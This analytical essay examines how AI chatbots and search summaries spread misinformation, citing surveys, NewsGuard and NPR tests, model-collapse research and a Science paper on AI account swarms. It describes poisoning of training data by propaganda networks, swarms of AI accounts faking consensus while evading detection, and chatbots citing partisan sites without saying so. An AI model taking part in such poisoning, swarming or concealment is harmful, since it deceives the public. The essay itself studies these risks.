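Many more people see AI summaries in search results than get news from chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 people in August 2026, 77% of US adults said they see such summaries at least sometimes, according to Eddy's *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (2026). In the same survey, 15% got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, according to the newsletter Plainspoke (2026). Worldwide, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, but only 1% call AI their main source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots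 for news* (2026).

Seven in ten US adults get news from search engines, often to find out whether a story is true, according to *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026). A false summary could therefore mislead people who are trying to be careful.

Relying on the same source also makes people's mistakes less independent. Suppose $n$ people each estimate some quantity, every estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

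$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If 100 people err independently, the typical error of their average is a tenth of one person's. If they share a chatbot and the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, rises to 0.1, the average's typical error is about a third of one person's, and asking a million more people would barely reduce it.

But a company can also correct a shared error in one place, more quickly than anyone can withdraw a rumour from thousands of separate posts. After NPR showed Microsoft some questions that its search engine Bing had answered badly, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for those questions.

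The number of people a poisoned answer misleads also depends on how many ask. If a system gives $Q$ answers a day, a share $p$ of them concern the poisoned subject, and a share $r$ of those repeat the falsehood, then $Q \times p \times r$ answers a day are poisoned. For example, if a system gives a billion answers a day, one in 100,000 concerns the subject, and 10% of those repeat the falsehood, then 1,000 answers a day are poisoned. Elections attract far more questions than an invented wristband, but only 8% of US adults had asked chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

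Some of those people will check the answer. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents, or almost half of those users, said they always or often click through to the original news source. The figure for search engines was 19% of all respondents. Chatbot users were more likely than search engine users to say they clicked to verify something, though people may exaggerate how often they do this.

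### False text that returns to the web

A false answer could last longer if somebody published it, other pages cited it, and a later model trained on those pages. Similar loops occurred before chatbots existed. In 2008 an American student added an invented nickname for the coati, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia as a joke. Newspapers repeated it, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as its source.

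Wikipedia is the obvious place to check whether AI output is making the information supply less reliable, because chatbots retrieve it, developers train on it, and anyone can edit it. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) reports that detectors set to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT flagged about 5% of the English articles created in August 2024. Many of the flagged articles promoted a business or a point of view, although AI text isn't necessarily false.

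In 2025 English Wikipedia's editors let administrators delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs of being unreviewed chatbot output. Such signs include remarks addressed to the chatbot's user and references to works that don't exist. In 2026 the editors prohibited using language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions such as basic copyediting. Editors can enforce these rules more easily against careless contributors than against a propagandist who removes the obvious signs.

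Wikipedia also links to propaganda sites. In 2025 the research groups DFRLab and CheckFirst found about 1,900 links to the Pravda network across 44 language editions. Some of these links may support harmless sentences, so the count measures how widely the network's pages had spread, not how many falsehoods Wikipedia repeated. The links add to the risk from edits timed to be included in a training snapshot.

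Nobody appears to have traced a planted falsehood from a chatbot's answer to a web page and then into a later model's parameters. There is better evidence that a government can influence models by controlling a country's media. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in which language models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. That influence is probably wider and longer-lasting than anything a few hundred planted pages could achieve, but it requires control over much of what a country publishes.

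### Model collapse

Generated text can also damage later models when nobody intends harm. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train a second model, and repeated the process. The models gradually lost rare material and then produced nonsense. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval building by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

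Rare material disappears first because a finite sample can miss it. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each model trains on 1,000 documents written by the one before. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies perfectly, the chance that none of the next 1,000 documents mentions the disease is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Once that happens, no later model can learn about the disease from this data.

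Developers don't normally throw away their old data, however. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding generated data to everything collected before. For linear regression, they proved that if the first model's error is $E$, replacement raises the error to $kE$ after $k$ generations. With accumulation, it is at most

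$$E\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{k^2}\right) < 1.65\,E$$

The error therefore stays bounded no matter how long the process continues. Their experiments with language models followed the same pattern. Shumailov and colleagues had also found that keeping just 10% of the original data greatly reduced the damage.

This is a good reason to think collapse is avoidable, but old pages can't describe new events. If generated pages crowd out original reporting on an obscure subject, developers may have little real data to keep. Model collapse is a form of pollution that doesn't require an attacker, but it could make an attacker's work easier by leaving more questions with few reliable pages that answer them.

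### Swarms of AI accounts

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of wide effects in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January. They describe groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories, pursue a common goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Members of a swarm could each write differently, so they might not give themselves away as older networks of fake accounts often did, by posting the same text at the same time.

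The argument is mainly that a swarm could fake agreement, and people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. The swarm could join separate communities, adopt each one's way of speaking and make the same claim in all of them, so the claim would seem to have support from every side. Real people might then repeat it. This would be a particular problem for systems like Community Notes, which treat agreement between opponents as a sign of quality.

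Schroeder and colleagues say explicitly that these harms are conditional. Their evidence is more about what could produce the harms than about the harms themselves: AI agents can coordinate and develop shared norms, language models can write persuasively, and deepfakes and fabricated news outlets appeared in several countries' 2024 election campaigns. The paper does not document a swarm that changed public opinion. In one experiment it cites on changing deep-seated beliefs, a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories, which is also evidence that AI can correct falsehoods.

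The paper also states that when developers retrain models, the Pravda network's stories become fixed in the models' parameters. This mechanism is plausible, but *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found little evidence that it explained chatbots' references to the network.

### Who sees misinformation, and what it changes

Sceptics point out that falsehoods can be very common online without reaching most people. In Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite this result but reply that human operators were slow and expensive, which AI could change, and that the operation also aimed to spread distrust.

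Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. Most people see little false and inflammatory content, and exposure is concentrated in a small group strongly motivated to look for it. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) applied this reasoning to AI in *Misinformation reloaded?*, arguing that if demand limits how much misinformation people consume, producing more of it will have little effect. Propagandists could already write convincing lies without AI, and there was little evidence that personalizing messages made them much more persuasive.

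The strongest recent reply comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a study in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to chatbots about political issues. The chatbots changed opinions, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. But the researchers had instructed the chatbots to persuade, and the participants had agreed to take part. A chatbot that repeats a false claim from a web page while answering a question may change opinions less.

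I also doubt that the findings about concentration carry over fully to AI summaries.

People who consume misinformation on social media often follow accounts that supply it, whereas a search engine can show an AI summary to someone who only wanted to check a fact. Simon's own recent work, *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), reports that an average of 20% of people across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the past week. Although exposure to AI summaries is broad, exposure to poisoned ones could still be tiny, and nobody has measured it.

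### Attacks compared with ordinary errors

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots, ordinary search results and AI summaries on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and complete failures were less common than in ordinary search results. AI summaries failed more often than search results, although Google's did much better than Bing's.

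NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a single sound link was enough to pass, even if the user never opened it. This standard is generous to search engines, which makes the chatbots' advantage more impressive. Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. The objection is fair, but it also means few people would encounter these particular failures.

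Ordinary errors are much more common. NPR also reports a study in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the sources they cited. Most of these claims were not invented, and some may have been true. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* reports that reviewers for the company Forum AI found material flaws in 90% of more than 12,500 answers. But the reviewers counted political slant and citations of foreign state media as well as factual errors, and one of the company's experts wrote the article. *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* reports that 44.4% of answers were at least partly wrong in a test of 75 questions about the 2026 Scottish election.

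These rates measure different things, so they can't be averaged, but even a much lower error rate would probably produce more false answers than most attacks. In the earlier example, poisoning produced 1,000 false answers a day. If 1% of the system's billion daily answers contained an ordinary error, there would be 10 million. An attack can still do more harm on the subject it targets, because the attacker decides which falsehood people read and when.

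Chatbots can also mislead people by citing a partisan source without saying it is partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes a September 2026 Politico article in which two NewsGuard analysts described a test of this. The analysts chose 12 "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local news outlets, and asked seven AI tools about candidates and issues those sites had covered. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

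The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. It would probably be lower for election questions in general, since the analysts based their questions on the sites' own coverage. Most answers that cited these sites also cited other sources. The rate doesn't measure false answers, because a partisan article can be accurate. But it does show how easily a chatbot can remove a warning that a reader might have noticed on the page.

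The line between a partisan source and an attack isn't always clear. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) investigated the Kalamazoo Beacon, which ChatGPT cited when it put a Michigan candidate's affordability plan at the top of an answer. The site had published only 16 stories, all about that candidate. Huo found that its source code, which software reads but most visitors never see, described it as a local news outlet. That suggests an attempt to influence search engines or chatbots, though nobody has established who runs the site. Google's products avoided promoting the network, so better source selection can reduce this problem without proof of the owner's intentions.

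### When people doubt sound sources

Fear of poisoning can do harm even when no poisoning has occurred, because distrust helps readers only if they reject mainly false claims. Suppose a source makes 95 true claims and 5 false ones, and a reader who used to believe them all starts to reject a tenth of them at random. On average, the reader rejects 9.5 true claims and 0.5 false ones.

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checking, media literacy tips and media coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced belief in false statements but also made people more doubtful of true ones.

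Dishonest people can exploit such doubts. Experts warn in AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI* that a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake. Schroeder and colleagues add that some manipulators may welcome being exposed because it spreads confusion, and that people may dismiss real users as bots. An attack could therefore reduce trust in a platform even if it changed no recommendations.

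The University of Oxford reported that trust in news was at 37% in 2026, the lowest since the survey series began in 2015, based on responses from almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. The figure does not link the decline to poisoning. But people who distrust news organisations may not believe them when they correct a chatbot, which would prolong the effects of any successful attack.

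Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that he asks a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first answer, and that this usually improves the answer. Opening the original source is still important, especially when the answer depends on a single page.
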